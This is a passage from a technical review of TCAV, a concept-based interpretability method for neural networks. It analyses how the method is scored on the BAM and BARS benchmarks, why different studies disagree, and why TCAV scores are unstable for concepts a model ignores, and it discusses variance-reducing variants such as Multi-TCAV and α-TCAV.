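For "dog", the first term is the dog's score for the class "dog" in the object model. The scene model has no "dog" class, so the second term is the dog's highest score for any of the ten scenes. Using the highest score makes sense if the aim is to catch false credit in any scene class.

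Since 0.5 is the neutral value of the sign-based TCAV score, a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5, which makes the ideal MCS 0.5:

| Effect of the irrelevant concept on the output | Relevant score | Irrelevant score | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it on half the images | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises it on every image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers it on every image | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An MCS of 1 is therefore as far from the ideal as an MCS of 0. Yang and Kim, however, treat a higher MCS as better for every method, including TCAV. By that standard, TCAV would get the best possible score if it wrongly indicated that dogs count against every scene. An MCS of 1 would be correct only if the scene model's output didn't change at all along the dog direction, because TCAV scores such a concept 0. Trained networks rarely have derivatives of exactly zero, so 0.5 is the more sensible target.

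Schrouff and colleagues propose an alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), and want its MCS to be positive and as large as possible. ICS keeps the size of the effect, so an irrelevant concept should score 0 and a relevant one should score well above 0. An MCS of 0.5 is perfect for sign-based TCAV but has no special meaning for ICS, so the two methods can't be ranked by which has the larger MCS.

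### Why an average is not enough

Suppose an analyst trains 100 CAVs for an irrelevant concept, and half of them score 1 and the other half 0. If the relevant concept always scores 1, the MCS is 0 in 50 runs and 1 in the other 50. The average is 0.5, although every run is wrong. The median is also unreliable. It is 0 when 51 runs give 0 and 49 give 1, but it becomes 1 if two runs switch from 0 to 1.

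Schrouff and colleagues therefore compute MCS separately for each CAV and look at the distribution. They use the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample:

1. Draw $N$ images and run them through both models, recording the activations.
2. For each model, layer and concept, draw $N$ of the recorded activations with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all. Train a CAV on this sample, and repeat to obtain $K$ CAVs.
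3. Compute a TCAV score with each CAV on images not used to train it.
4. Subtract the irrelevant score from the relevant one to get $K$ values of MCS.
5. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as a 95% interval.

When $N$ is large, each sample leaves out about 37% of the images. The interval shows how much the result varies with the probe set. It doesn't include variation from retraining the two classifiers, because they stay fixed throughout.

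Even the interval can hide how the runs are distributed. Fifty runs at 0 and fifty at 1 give an interval from 0 to 1, and so would 100 runs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only the even spread has many runs close to the ideal. A plot of all the values shows the difference. Plotting the relevant and irrelevant scores separately helps too, because a relevant score of 0.5 and an irrelevant score of 0 also give an MCS of 0.5.

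### What taking the highest class does to the score

The 0.5 target assumes that the highest score over all classes can be 0.5. The following derivation, which is not from either paper, shows that this is impossible in some layers.

Image classifiers usually turn their logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $v_C$ the CAV, then

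$$\sum_k \nabla p_k \cdot v_C = \nabla \Big(\sum_k p_k\Big) \cdot v_C = \nabla 1 \cdot v_C = 0 .$$

A step along the CAV can raise one class's probability only by lowering others. So on any picture, at least one class has a positive sensitivity unless all of them are zero. This doesn't determine the highest score, because Kim and colleagues score each class on its own images. For example, a step towards "red" might make a model slightly less sure of "vertical" on vertical bars and of "horizontal" on horizontal ones, in which case both classes would score 0.

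The last hidden layer leaves no such freedom. Each logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights $w_k$, so a step along the CAV changes it at the same rate $u_k = w_k \cdot v_C$ on every picture. For the probabilities this gives

$$\nabla p_k \cdot v_C = p_k \Big( u_k - \sum_j p_j u_j \Big).$$

The sum is a weighted average of all the rates. The class with the largest rate is above that average on every picture, however small its lead, so its TCAV score is exactly 1. This holds for any direction, even a random one, unless all the rates are equal. The MCS can then never exceed 0, though its ideal value is 0.5. The same is true if the analyst takes the CAV from the logits.

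Differentiating the logits instead of the probabilities hardly helps. The sensitivity is then $u_k$ itself, which has the same sign on every picture, so each class scores either 0 or 1. If the ten signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that no class scores 1 would be only 1 in 1,024.

In earlier layers the signs can vary from picture to picture, but the highest of ten scores still tends to be too high. With 100 pictures per class and signs as random as coin tosses, each class would score about 0.5, but the highest of the ten would average about 0.58. An explanation without any bias would then get an MCS of about 0.42.

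These results are hard to reconcile with the median MCS of 1.00 that Schrouff and colleagues report for "dog" and "bird" at the last layer of their BAM models. An MCS of 1 requires the dog to score 0 for all ten scenes. That is impossible with probabilities, apart from rounding errors, and should be very rare with logits.

It isn't clear which output they differentiated. In their derivation for models with several classes, $h_k$ is a softmax probability, but in their derivation for two classes, the sensitivity is $w \cdot v_C$, the derivative of the logit. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity with the logit, but their released code seems to use something else. According to a comment in that code, quoted in the PyTorch forum question *Gradient of activation arrays*, the gradient points in the direction that decreases the class probability, so the code counts negative dot products. This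 fits the gradient of the usual training loss, $-\log p_k$, which always points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the probability.

Neither choice explains the 1.00, so the calculation probably differed from the printed formula, perhaps by using a single scene class. BARS has a simple explanation if its models have one output, as the two-class derivation assumes. The maximum is then taken over only one class, and an irrelevant concept has to score 0 or 1 at the last hidden layer. In both benchmarks, a reported MCS of 1 still means that the irrelevant concept scored 0 rather than the neutral 0.5, and an MCS of 0 usually means that both concepts scored 1.

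### Two measures for single pictures

BAM has two other measures, which compare explanations of two versions of the same picture within one model. The input dependence rate (IDR) uses the scene model and is the percentage of correctly classified pictures in which a region gets less credit when it contains the pasted object than when it shows the original background. A random saliency map would score about 50%. Yang and Kim call 100% minus the IDR the false positive rate.

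The measure assumes that the object matters less to the scene model than the background it covers. In support, Yang and Kim report that removing the object made the model more confident on most pictures, though they give the share as 86.7% in the text and 79.5% for the scene model in their table. On the remaining pictures, they write, confidence stayed roughly the same, so it is less clear that a correct explanation has to favour the background there. Li and colleagues define IDR the other way round, so in their paper lower is better.

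The input independence rate (IIR) tests whether an explanation changes when the model's output doesn't. Yang and Kim start with a patch showing a dog and adjust its pixels, keeping the dog recognisable, until adding the patch to a scene barely changes the logits. In one example, the patch moved the logit vector by a distance of 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. IIR is the share of pictures in which the patch changes the credit the explanation gives to the region it covers by less than 10%, a threshold they chose by eye. IIR works with any model that provides gradients and doesn't require BAM's images.

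Yang and Kim apply neither measure to TCAV because both need a score for a region of a single picture, and TCAV gives one score for a whole class. Conceptual sensitivity can be computed for a single picture, but for a direction in the activations rather than a region of the picture. An analyst could compare a scene's sensitivity to "dog" with and without the dog, but no CAV corresponds to "whatever the dog was covering". MCS is therefore the only one of BAM's three measures that can test TCAV.

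## Does TCAV tell the concept a model uses from the one it ignores?

The two main tests of TCAV on these benchmarks seem to contradict each other. In 2019, Yang and Kim compared TCAV with six saliency methods on BAM, and TCAV ranked first. Two years later, Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV rated colour as significant in a BARS model that ignores colour. Been Kim, the first author of the original TCAV paper, worked on both studies. Most of the difference comes from which concepts the two groups tested and how they combined many scores into one result.

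### First place on BAM

The simplest of the six saliency methods takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and four others are variations on it. Grad-CAM, the sixth, uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer.

Yang and Kim ranked the methods by model contrast score (MCS), here the dog's score in the object model minus its score in the scene model. TCAV had the highest MCS, followed closely by Grad-CAM. The size and position of the pasted objects made little difference. Most of the saliency maps changed in the right direction from one model to the other, but some changed very little. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, kept showing the dog's edges even as the dog became less useful to the model.

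TCAV also came first on the graded sets, in which a dog appears in one to ten of the scene classes. Its scores for "dog" correlated best with the accuracy each model loses without the dog, again just ahead of Grad-CAM. A method that scored 1 for the six models that rely on the dog and 0 for the four that don't would reach a correlation of 0.97. One false score of 1 among the four would reduce that to about 0.8, and two to about 0.6. TCAV's first place suggests that it made few such mistakes. This is the best evidence for TCAV in the 2019 study, because all ten models do the same task and differ only in how often they saw a dog in training.

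Ranking first on MCS is weaker evidence, because MCS depends on the scale of a method's scores. Li and colleagues didn't test TCAV, but in their ResNet50 models the MCS was only 0.071 for the plain gradient, 0.046 for integrated gradients and 0.024 for guided backpropagation. Sign-based TCAV would ideally have an MCS of 0.5, higher than all three, and its MCS would be higher still if it wrongly scored the dog 0 in the scene model.

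Yang and Kim also ran TCAV with random CAVs. These represent no concept, so their TCAV scores should be about the same in both models. The July version of the paper reports an MCS of −0.3, a large error for a measure with an ideal value of 0.5. This suggests that a TCAV score can depend heavily on something other than the concept.

### Colour in a model that ignores it

Schrouff and colleagues started with the BARS orientation model, whose output hardly changes when a program recolors the bar. They trained one set of CAVs pointing from red to green and another pointing from horizontal to vertical. They also trained CAVs on the same activations with the concept labels shuffled, and called a TCAV score significant if it differed from the scores of these shuffled-label CAVs.

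Orientation had a positive influence on the output at all three layers, as it should. Colour was significant at two of the three, even after correcting for testing several layers and concepts. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the sign-based score does not measure their size.

The sign of the supposed influence also changed with depth. A step from red towards green raised the output at the first two layers and lowered it at the third. Repainting a bar has only one average effect on the output, regardless of layer, so if all three CAVs represented a change of paint correctly, steps along them would all change the output in the same direction.

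The next table gives the median MCS of sign-based TCAV on BARS, with 95% intervals from resampling the probe images. The "colour" column is colour's score in the colour model minus its score in the orientation model, so it shows whether TCAV falsely attributes importance to colour. The "orientation" column is orientation's score in the orientation model minus its score in the colour model. The ideal value is 0.5 throughout.

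| Layer | Colour | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |

None of the medians is near 0.5, and five of the six intervals run from 0 to 1. Schrouff and colleagues explain that the score of an irrelevant concept is usually 0 or 1 and flips between them from one resample to the next. An analyst who ran TCAV once could therefore conclude that green paint always makes the model favour "vertical", and another with a different sample of the same bars could conclude the opposite.

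The intervals don't show how often the flips happen. If every resample gives an MCS of 0 or 1, a median of 1 with a lower limit of 0 means only that between 2.5% and 50% of the resamples gave 0.

TCAV fails differently on colour at layer 2. The interval there has zero width, so in nearly every resample colour scored the same in the model that ignores it as in the model that needs it. Since the sensitivities at that layer were mostly positive, both scores were probably 1. Repeating the test many times to guard against chance would give the same wrong answer each time, and would probably lead an analyst to trust it more.

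Goyal and colleagues reported a third result in 2019, also on balanced bars. TCAV gave colour a score of zero in their orientation classifier, which they took as correct because the classifier ignores colour. But a neutral concept should get a sign-based score of about 0.5. Zero is also one of the two values that Schrouff and colleagues' scores jump between, so a single run that gave 0 is no evidence against their finding. Goyal and colleagues may have recorded zero because colour failed a significance test, in which case TCAV gave the correct result for their network.

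### Objects and scenes

Schrouff and colleagues repeated the test on BAM with three objects and three scenes. The table gives the median MCS and 95% interval at four depths of their ResNet50 models, from the output of a fairly early group of layers (conv3) to the logits (last).

| Concept | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.21 (−0.11 to 0.61) | 0.42 (−0.19 to 0.86) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |
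| Bird | 0.15 (−0.26 to 0.47) | 0.70 (−0.02 to 0.96) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| Dog | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| Bamboo forest | 0.36 (0.08 to 0.62) | 0.52 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) |
| Bedroom | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
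| Bowling alley | 0.29 (−0.08 to 0.52) | 0.56 (0.26 to 0.86) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.06 (0.00 to 1.00) |

The results depend strongly on the layer tested. At conv5 and the last layer, ten of the twelve intervals run from 0 to 1, as they do in BARS. At conv4, all six medians lie within 0.2 of the ideal, and for the three scenes the whole interval is above zero. An analyst who tested "bedroom" at conv4 would nearly always find the concept more important to the scene model than to the object model, but the size of the difference would vary a lot between runs.

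Sign-based scores are least stable in deep layers, but analysts have reasons to use those layers. Schrouff and colleagues judge the deepest layers to be the most suitable for TCAV, based on their experiments with ordinary photographs. For objects, an analyst has little choice, because a linear classifier can recognise them only in the deep layers of the object model.

A small or carelessly built probe set doesn't seem to be the main problem. Schrouff and colleagues tried three kinds of linear classifier and kept the one that best recognised concepts in new images. They also enlarged the probe set with flipped copies of the images and copies with altered contrast, brightness and colour. This did not consistently improve the MCS of sign-based TCAV.

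However, the numbers from the two deepest layers need some caution. At the last layer, taking the highest score over ten classes nearly always gives an ignored concept a score of 1, so the zeros for scenes could come from the formula alone. The same applies to conv5, because between conv5 and the logits ResNet50 only averages each channel over the picture and takes weighted sums. But the formula can't explain the five medians of 0.85 or more at conv5, which are as puzzling as the medians for "dog" and "bird" at the last layer.

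BARS doesn't have this problem if its models have a single output. The colour column of the BARS table is therefore the strongest evidence against TCAV, although it comes from one pair of small networks.

### Half of the tests use a concept the model doesn't encode

An ignored concept tests whether TCAV can tell encoded from used only if the concept is easy to read from the model's activations. If the model doesn't represent the concept, the CAV points in a more or less arbitrary direction, and an analyst should discard it before calculating any score. Colour in the orientation model and scenes in the object model are suitable tests because linear classifiers can read both easily. They can hardly read orientation in the colour model or objects in the scene model. Scenes are a particularly clean test in the shallowest layers, which kept their ImageNet weights in both the object and scene models.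 The same picture produces the same activations there in either model, so any systematic difference in the scores must come from how the later layers use those activations.

Orientation in the colour model should have failed the encoding test that Schrouff and colleagues propose. The real CAVs averaged 59%, 54% and 51% at the three layers, with standard deviations across resamples of 5.6, 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. If shuffled CAVs average 50% and vary by as much, they would match or beat the real ones roughly 13%, 27% and 44% of the time, but passing the test requires a rate below 5%.

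The MCS tables still include these pairings because the formula needs a score from both models. The orientation column of the BARS table therefore shows what happens when an analyst skips the encoding test. The full procedure handles this case correctly, because an analyst who ran the test would find no usable direction for orientation in the colour model and would not calculate a score. The BAM object rows have the same weakness. At conv3, neither model has a good direction for "dog", so the median MCS of 0.04 there is unsurprising.

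Without those pairings, the three colour results and twelve scene results remain. The six scene results at conv3 and conv4 have medians within 0.21 of the ideal, but the other nine medians are at least 0.35 away. So the instability also affects concepts that the network does encode. The encoding test can't reveal the error for colour, because every colour CAV passes it with a perfect score.

### Why the two studies disagree

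Yang and Kim published a single TCAV result for each pair of models, based on averages over the layers that passed a t-test at the 0.01 level. This averaging can hide the errors that Schrouff and colleagues found. In the BAM table above, the medians for "dog" are 0.04, 0.37, 1.00 and 1.00. Their average is 0.60, which looks like a good result even though three of the four are far from 0.5.

False scores of 0 and 1 push the MCS in opposite directions, so they cancel when there are enough of each. This effect is even stronger over all the concepts. The 24 medians for BAM average 0.48 and the six for BARS average 0.49, almost exactly the ideal value, but only five of these 30 medians lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

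The t-test removes some of the unstable scores before the averaging. Suppose the dog's score in the scene model jumps evenly between 0 and 1 at some layer. Its mean is then 0.5, so the layer passes a test against 0.5 only about once in a hundred times. A comparison with random CAVs would usually reject the layer too, if the random CAVs' scores jump in the same way. The test keeps the worst instability out of the final number, but also hides it. A layer that gives the same false score every time, like layer 2 for colour in BARS, would pass easily.

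The t-test needs several scores, so Yang and Kim must have trained more than one CAV per layer. Unlike Schrouff and colleagues, they didn't report how much the results varied with the probe images. Their check on object size and position varies the images being explained, so it doesn't show how much the direction TCAV learns depends on the probe images.

The choice of concept also favoured TCAV in 2019. Yang and Kim tested "dog", and PyPI also describes the released test as comparing one object concept between the two models. In the 2021 results, "dog" has the second-highest average of the six concepts over the four depths, while "bamboo forest" averages only 0.22. More importantly, objects are the easy case because the scene model barely encodes them. Yang and Kim never used TCAV to test the hard case, a scene in the object model. Their dog CAV may have been easier to learn than those of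 Schrouff and colleagues, though, since it only had to separate pictures with a pasted dog from pictures with nothing pasted on them.

The two groups also interpret MCS differently. Yang and Kim treat higher scores as better, so the medians of 1.00 in both tables would be TCAV's best results by their standard. Schrouff and colleagues use a target of 0.5 and count the same medians as errors.

Given these differences, the two results are compatible. TCAV can rank first among seven methods and still give wrong scores at individual layers, since the other six have faults too. The 2019 results support using an object's TCAV score, averaged over several layers, as a rough guide to which of two models relies more on that object. They don't support using a single layer's score to judge a single model, although people often use TCAV that way. The 2021 results are better evidence about that use, because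 they show each layer separately and include concepts that the model encodes but ignores.

Differences between the networks could still account for part of the gap. Yang and Kim retrained every layer of their models, and their object model was more accurate than those of Schrouff and colleagues. Yang and Kim released their models and the code for scoring "dog", so this could be checked directly by scoring both "dog" and "bedroom" in both of the 2019 models, one layer at a time, with many resampled probe sets. If the scores for "bedroom" in the object model still jumped between 0 and 1 in the deep layers, differences between the networks would not explain the gap.

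## Why does TCAV give weight to a concept the model ignores?

When a BARS model ignores colour, TCAV tends to give colour a score of 0 or 1 instead of the neutral 0.5, and drawing new probe images can flip the score from one to the other. A network with only two activations reproduces both errors.

Let its last hidden layer consist of $a_1$, which is 5 for a vertical bar and −5 for a horizontal one, and $a_2$, which is 5 for green and −5 for red. The output is the probability of "vertical":

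$$h(a) = \sigma(w \cdot a), \qquad w = (1,\ 0.01), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

The CAV for orientation is (1, 0), and the CAV for colour is (0, 1), which points from red to green. The sensitivity to a concept with CAV $v$ is $\sigma'(w \cdot a)\,(w \cdot v)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid $\sigma$.

| Bar | Activations | Probability of "vertical" | Sensitivity to orientation | Sensitivity to colour |
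|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, green | (5, 5) | 0.9936 | 0.0063 | 0.000063 |
| Vertical, red | (5, −5) | 0.9930 | 0.0070 | 0.000070 |
| Horizontal, green | (−5, 5) | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 0.000070 |
| Horizontal, red | (−5, −5) | 0.0064 | 0.0063 | 0.000063 |

Repainting a bar changes the probability by 0.0007, even less than the 0.0011 that Schrouff and colleagues measured in their orientation model. Turning the bar on its side changes the probability by 0.99. But the sensitivity to colour is positive on every picture, so colour's sign-based score is 1, the same as orientation's.

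If the small weight is changed from 0.01 to −0.01, the network still classifies every bar correctly, but all the sensitivities to colour become negative and the score falls to 0. With balanced labels, training does not favour either sign, and it will rarely leave the weight at exactly zero.

### The sign discards the size

In this layer, the sensitivity has the same sign as $w \cdot v$ on every picture. A weight of 0.0000001 would therefore give colour a score of 1, just as a weight of 0.01 does. Better probe images wouldn't help, because (0, 1) is already the exact direction for colour.

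TCAV uses the signs of derivatives partly because, as Schrouff and colleagues explain, nobody knows in advance what counts as a large derivative. In the example, if the network stored green as 500 and red as −500 and kept the same weight of 0.01, repainting the bar would change the logit by 10, as much as turning the bar does. The derivative of the logit along the colour CAV would still be only 0.01. A concept can therefore be important despite a small derivative if changing it moves the activations a long way.

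### A tilt of half a degree

An analyst has to estimate the CAV for colour from a sample, and the estimate is never exactly (0, 1). If it leans by an angle $\theta$ towards "vertical", the derivative of the logit along it is $\sin\theta + 0.01\cos\theta$. A lean of 0.57 degrees towards "horizontal" makes the derivative zero, and any further lean changes colour's score from 1 to 0. The CAV for orientation would have to turn by more than 89 degrees before its score changed.

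Suppose the analyst computes the colour CAV by subtracting the average activation of 50 red bars from that of 50 green bars. If 27 of the green bars and 23 of the red bars are vertical by chance, the CAV leans 4.6 degrees towards "vertical" and colour scores 1. If the counts are reversed, it leans equally far towards "horizontal" and colour scores 0. Over all possible draws, colour scores 1 about 54% of the time and 0 about 46%. The analyst would need about 19,000 bars of each colour to get the same score in 97.5% of draws, and the score would wrongly be 1.

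A support vector machine would avoid this tilt, because only the bars nearest the boundary determine its direction. But real activations are noisy, and noise near the boundary would tilt the direction too.

### Many directions separate the same images

Every direction within 45 degrees of (0, 1) separates the green bars from the red ones perfectly, including bars the analyst has never used. About half of these directions give colour a score of 1, and the rest give it a score of 0. Perfect accuracy on new images shows that the layer encodes colour, but it doesn't narrow the direction nearly enough to determine whether the score is 1 or 0.

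Wide layers leave even more freedom in the choice of CAV. Some ResNet50 layers have hundreds of thousands of activations. If a layer has 400,000 and the probe set contains 200 images, at least 399,800 independent directions are perpendicular to the activations of every probe image. Adding any of them to the CAV leaves the classifier's output on all 200 images unchanged but can change the sensitivity. Most classifiers penalise large weights and so add none of these directions. That makes the CAV unique for a given probe set, but a different probe set leaves different directions unconstrained.

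Schrouff and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different samples diverge more when there are fewer images per activation. They point out that the typical cosine between two unrelated vectors is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. In 400,000 dimensions it is about 0.0016. The CAV of an ignored concept may be no better aligned with the gradient than that, in which case chance determines the sign of the cosine.

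More probe images make the CAV steadier in both narrow and wide layers, but they don't correct the loss of size. That loss explains how TCAV can give an ignored concept the same false score in nearly every resample, as it did for colour at the second BARS layer.

### How fast a CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much a CAV varies when the analyst keeps the same concept images but draws new random ones. They chose this set-up because concept images are scarce (a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50) while random photographs are plentiful. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Let $\beta_N$ be the CAV, before scaling to length one, from $N$ random images. Then, as $N$ grows,

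$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

so the errors approach a normal distribution whose spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The theorem needs four assumptions. The random images must surround the average concept image in activation space, so that some lie beyond it in every direction. Their activations must not have heavy tails. The classifier's intercept must fall at the right rate as random images come to outnumber concept images. The CAV must converge to some fixed vector $\beta_\infty$. This last assumption supplies much of the result, since only the speed of convergence is left to prove.

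Under one further technical condition, the total variance of the CAV falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. For a fixed image $x$, the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate, to about $V(x)/N$. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the same rate for support vector machines and for the difference between two averages.

The theory has two limitations that matter for ignored concepts. The vector $\beta_\infty$ depends on which concept images are used, so even unlimited random photographs don't remove the error from having only 50 concept images. The theorem also applies when $N$ grows while the number of activations stays fixed, so it doesn't describe a layer with far more activations than images.

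### Why the score may not settle

The variance of the TCAV score needn't shrink with that of the CAV. If $S_\infty(x)$ is the sensitivity along $\beta_\infty$, the normal approximation gives

$$P(S_N(x) > 0) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\, S_\infty(x)}{\sqrt{V(x)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $S_\infty(x)$ is positive, the probability rises towards 1. If it is exactly zero, the probability stays at one half however many images the analyst adds. The sensitivity gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss. Since all the pictures share one CAV, their signs can flip together, and averaging over a class then brings little relief.

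Wenkmann and Garreau tested several kinds of model, including image classifiers, an income model, text models and models that combine images with text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They report that in most settings the variance of the CAV fell roughly as $1/N$ while the variance of the score levelled off. They offer "borderline points", their term for pictures with a sensitivity at or near zero, as an intuitive explanation for this result, not a proven one.

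Their appendix gives fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, in which $b$ is the variance that more random images would not remove. These are the curves for one layer of ResNet50, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", and one layer of the language model BERT, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives:

| Model | Classifier | Variance of the CAV | Variance of the TCAV score |
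|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.017/N + 0.0031 |
| ResNet50 | Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.040/N + 0.0013 |
| ResNet50 | Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.043/N + 0.0003 |
| BERT | Support vector machine | 3.02/N + 0.298 | 0.235/N + 0.037 |
| BERT | Logistic regression | 4.27/N + 0.096 | 0.329/N + 0.023 |
| BERT | Difference of averages | 3.27/N + 0.000 | 0.449/N + 0.000 |

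The remaining variance can matter in practice. For BERT with logistic regression, a variance of 0.023 means a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But the table doesn't fit the explanation from borderline points very well. In both models, the classifiers with the larger constant for the score also have the larger constant for the CAV, and both constants are nearly zero with the difference of averages. If borderline points were the main cause, the score should stay unstable with the difference of averages too, because it uses the same signs. Much of the plateau may instead come from CAVs that had not settled, particularly with the support vector machine. The fits are rough, though, and different classifiers may have different borderline pictures.

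These tests also used concepts that may well matter to the models. An ignored concept is a harder case, because its sensitivity can be close to zero on every picture at once. A sensitivity that is small but not zero does settle with enough images, which in the bars example means 19,000 of each colour.

### Averaging many CAVs

Kim and colleagues dealt with unstable scores by averaging several runs. Wenkmann and Garreau support this when the goal is a stable score. They recommend dividing the $R$ available random images into $s$ separate sets, training a CAV on each, and averaging the $s$ scores. The variance of an average of $s$ independent scores is the variance of a single score divided by $s$. When they divided 2,000 random images into more and more sets, the variance of the average fell as this predicts. When the goal is a stable CAV, such as one for steering a model's behaviour, they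 recommend training a single CAV on as many images as possible.

Schnoor and colleagues call the average Multi-TCAV and argue against splitting the images. They treat the sensitivity of one fixed picture as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts all the probe images. A neutral concept has $\mu = 0$, and a concept that raises the output has $\mu > 0$. The picture's sign-based score is 1 with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$ and 0 otherwise. For a neutral concept, the variance of this score is 1/4 for every $N$, which is the largest variance a quantity between 0 and 1 can have.

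Each of the $s$ CAVs in Multi-TCAV uses only $n = N/s$ images, so it is noisier than a CAV from the full set. The average score becomes $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\mu/\sigma)$, which is closer to 0.5. For example, if $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$, a fairly clear positive influence, the average score is 0.98 with one CAV from all the images but 0.81 with five CAVs that each use a fifth of them.

By the same formulas, splitting can raise the variance. In this example it rises from 0.022 to 0.030, because the weaker CAVs give the wrong sign often enough to outweigh the benefit of averaging. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice assumes that a score's variance stays about the same when its CAV uses fewer images, which is true when the concept has little influence but not when its influence is clear. For a concept the model ignores, splitting helps and correctly moves the score towards 0.5.

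### Replacing the jump with a curve

Schnoor and colleagues trace the instability to the jump at zero. The sign-based score counts a sensitivity of 0.0001 as 1 and a sensitivity of −0.0001 as 0, so a negligible change in the CAV can have the largest possible effect. Their α-TCAV replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For a single CAV and $m$ pictures of class $k$, it is

$$\alpha\text{-TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x_i)\big).$$

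The parameter $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the curve. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the curve becomes a step and the score becomes the original score. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every concept's score approaches 0.5. With $\alpha = 3$ and derivatives of the logit, colour scores 0.51 in the two-activation network and orientation scores 0.999. Flipping the sign of colour's small weight lowers its score only to 0.49.

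Schnoor and colleagues propose two values of $\alpha$, both of which depend on how noisy the CAV is:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}, \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

With $\alpha^*$, a single CAV from all the images has the same average score as Multi-TCAV with $s$ batches. The analyst doesn't split the images, so $s$ only controls how conservative the score is. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score is the probability that $\mu$ is positive, given the observed sensitivity and a flat prior, which treats all values of $\mu$ as equally plausible beforehand. A score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance that the concept raises the output on that picture.

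The next table compares the scores for one picture under the normal model. The last column is for a neutral concept and $s = 5$.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation when $\mu = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-based TCAV | $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$ | 0.50 |
| Multi-TCAV | $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/(\sigma\sqrt{s}))$ | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ | $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/(\sigma\sqrt{s}))$ | 0.18 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$ | 0.29 |

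At neutrality, $\alpha^*$-TCAV has 2/3 the variance of Multi-TCAV with two batches, and the ratio approaches $2/\pi$, about 0.64, as the number of batches grows. Multi-TCAV has more variance because it adds randomness through the way the images happen to fall into batches. Given the CAV from all the images, $\alpha^*$-TCAV equals the average Multi-TCAV score over that extra randomness, so its variance can't be larger.

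Schnoor and colleagues prove that this also holds for the score of a whole class, where all the pictures share one CAV. The proof assumes that the CAVs from the batches are independent and normally distributed and that the analyst knows their covariance. In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariance, so the equality may not be exact.

To score a whole class, they divide each picture's sensitivity $S_i$ by its own standard deviation, because the same error in the CAV matters more for some gradients than for others. The standard deviation is $\tau_i = \sqrt{z_i^\top \Sigma z_i}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the CAV and $z_i$ is the gradient for picture $i$. The score is the average of $\Phi(S_i/\tau_i)$ for the version with $\alpha^\dagger$, and of $\Phi(S_i/(\tau_i\sqrt{s-1}))$ for the version with $\alpha^*$. They give a picture with a gradient of zero a score of 0.5, which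 corrects the original method's treatment of it as a negative influence.

These changes remove the large jumps, but a neutral concept still doesn't get a steady score of 0.5. With $\alpha^\dagger$, its score for one picture is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it reaches 0.9 or higher one time in ten. Using more images doesn't narrow this range, because the curve gets steeper at the same rate as the sensitivity gets smaller. The same happens with $\alpha^*$ if $s$ stays fixed.

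### Tests on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labeled by species and attribute. They kept the layers of a ResNet-18 fixed, trained a new nonlinear classifier on top, and repeated this with three random seeds. They scored ten attributes for ten species, using 40, 160 or 400 probe images and 250 new draws in each setting. Multi-TCAV used five batches.

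Sign-based TCAV varied most from draw to draw, and $\alpha^*$-TCAV varied least. The average of $\alpha^*$-TCAV closely followed that of Multi-TCAV, as the theory predicts. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as $1/N$, and the variance of the class scores generally fell more slowly.

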